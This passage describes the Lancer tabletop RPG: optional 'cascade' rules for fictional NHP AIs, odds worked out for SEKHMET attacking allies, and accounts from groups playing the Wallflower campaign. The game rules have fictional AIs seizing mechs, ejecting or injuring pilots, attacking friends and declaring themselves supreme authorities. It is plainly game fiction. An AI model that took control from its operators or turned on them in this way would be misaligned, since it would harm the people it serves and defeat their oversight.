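| ATHENA | Fills the displays with false images, sends the enemy a live map or overheats the mech with an overly detailed simulation | Hunts for hidden information and tries to control chaotic situations |
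| ASURA | Moves fast enough to injure the pilot, or can barely act | Settles on an ideal outcome and will accept damage to itself to reach it |
| LUCIFER | Ejects the pilot for being "too timid", or floods them with data | Acts at once and treats anyone who slows it down as an obstacle |
| OSIRIS | Hacks friends and enemies alike, or declares itself the supreme authority | Becomes a godlike autocrat, then starts to lose its sense of self |

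SEKHMET, an aggressive combat NHP that normally attacks whoever is nearest, has three cascade results on Chartopia. On a 3, it becomes obsessed with one random target. It walks past closer enemies to reach that target, attacks until the target is destroyed and then keeps mauling the wreck. Nothing in the result ends the obsession, so the pilot has to shut down the mech. If there are three enemies and two friendly mechs on the map, and the GM includes all five in the draw, SEKHMET has a two in five chance of picking a friend. Since a cascade roll has a 1 in 20 chance of causing cascade, the chance that any one roll leads to SEKHMET hunting a friend is 1/20 × 1/3 × 2/5, or 1 in 150.

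Some results also change the official core rules, under which a cascading NHP always takes control of the mech. One of ATHENA's results and one of OSIRIS's leave the pilot in control. The designer Valkyrion is still revising *Prototype Pattern Groups*, which includes the optional cascade rules, in response to players' feedback.

### The campaign at the table

Tave told Goonhammer that players love *Wallflower* but that it is dense, with so much background that newcomers can feel overwhelmed. He wrote the shorter adventure *Operation Solstice Rain* partly to give them an easier start, and included illustrated battle maps because players wanted them. One buyer on Massif Press's online store praised *Solstice Rain* for teaching GMs how to set up maps, which the buyer said *Wallflower* did not do "at all".

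Groups have had different experiences of the campaign despite its fixed plot. Condit read the book only after playing through *Wallflower* and was surprised by how much of it the group had never seen. Tave said the same had happened to many players.

In Shaw's log of one group's campaign, three pilots landed at Evergreen and Patience received them at the governor's farm. Patience blamed the attacks on ordinary raiders using insect armour to frighten people. "I fear death for my people, I fear total colony collapse," Patience told them, but said the most pressing fear was hysteria about giant insects. The pilots asked some questions and went off to print their mechs. They seem to have treated Patience as they would any worried official, and the log mentions no discussion of shackles. Shaw had warned the players about war, colonialism and trauma in the campaign. Stark's content warnings for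 *Legionnaire* also include slavery. Shaw's log ends after that first session, before the pilots have fought anyone, including Beggar One.

SniperGuy's group, playing its own story, was less consistent. Two of its pilots crossed farmland at night, chased by a giant insect, to recover NHPs whose caskets had apparently ejected from the mechs they had left on a moon. They told the farmer who might have them that they were looking for their property, and passed the NHPs off as ordinary advanced computers. On another planet, the NHP running a corporate colony asked the group to deal with some pirates, who turned out to be building a cannon to destroy the colony's town. One pirate suggested instead hiring the pilots to kill the NHP and taking over the colony. The pilots sabotaged the cannon, delaying it by several weeks, then accepted a box of pornography from the pirates and left.
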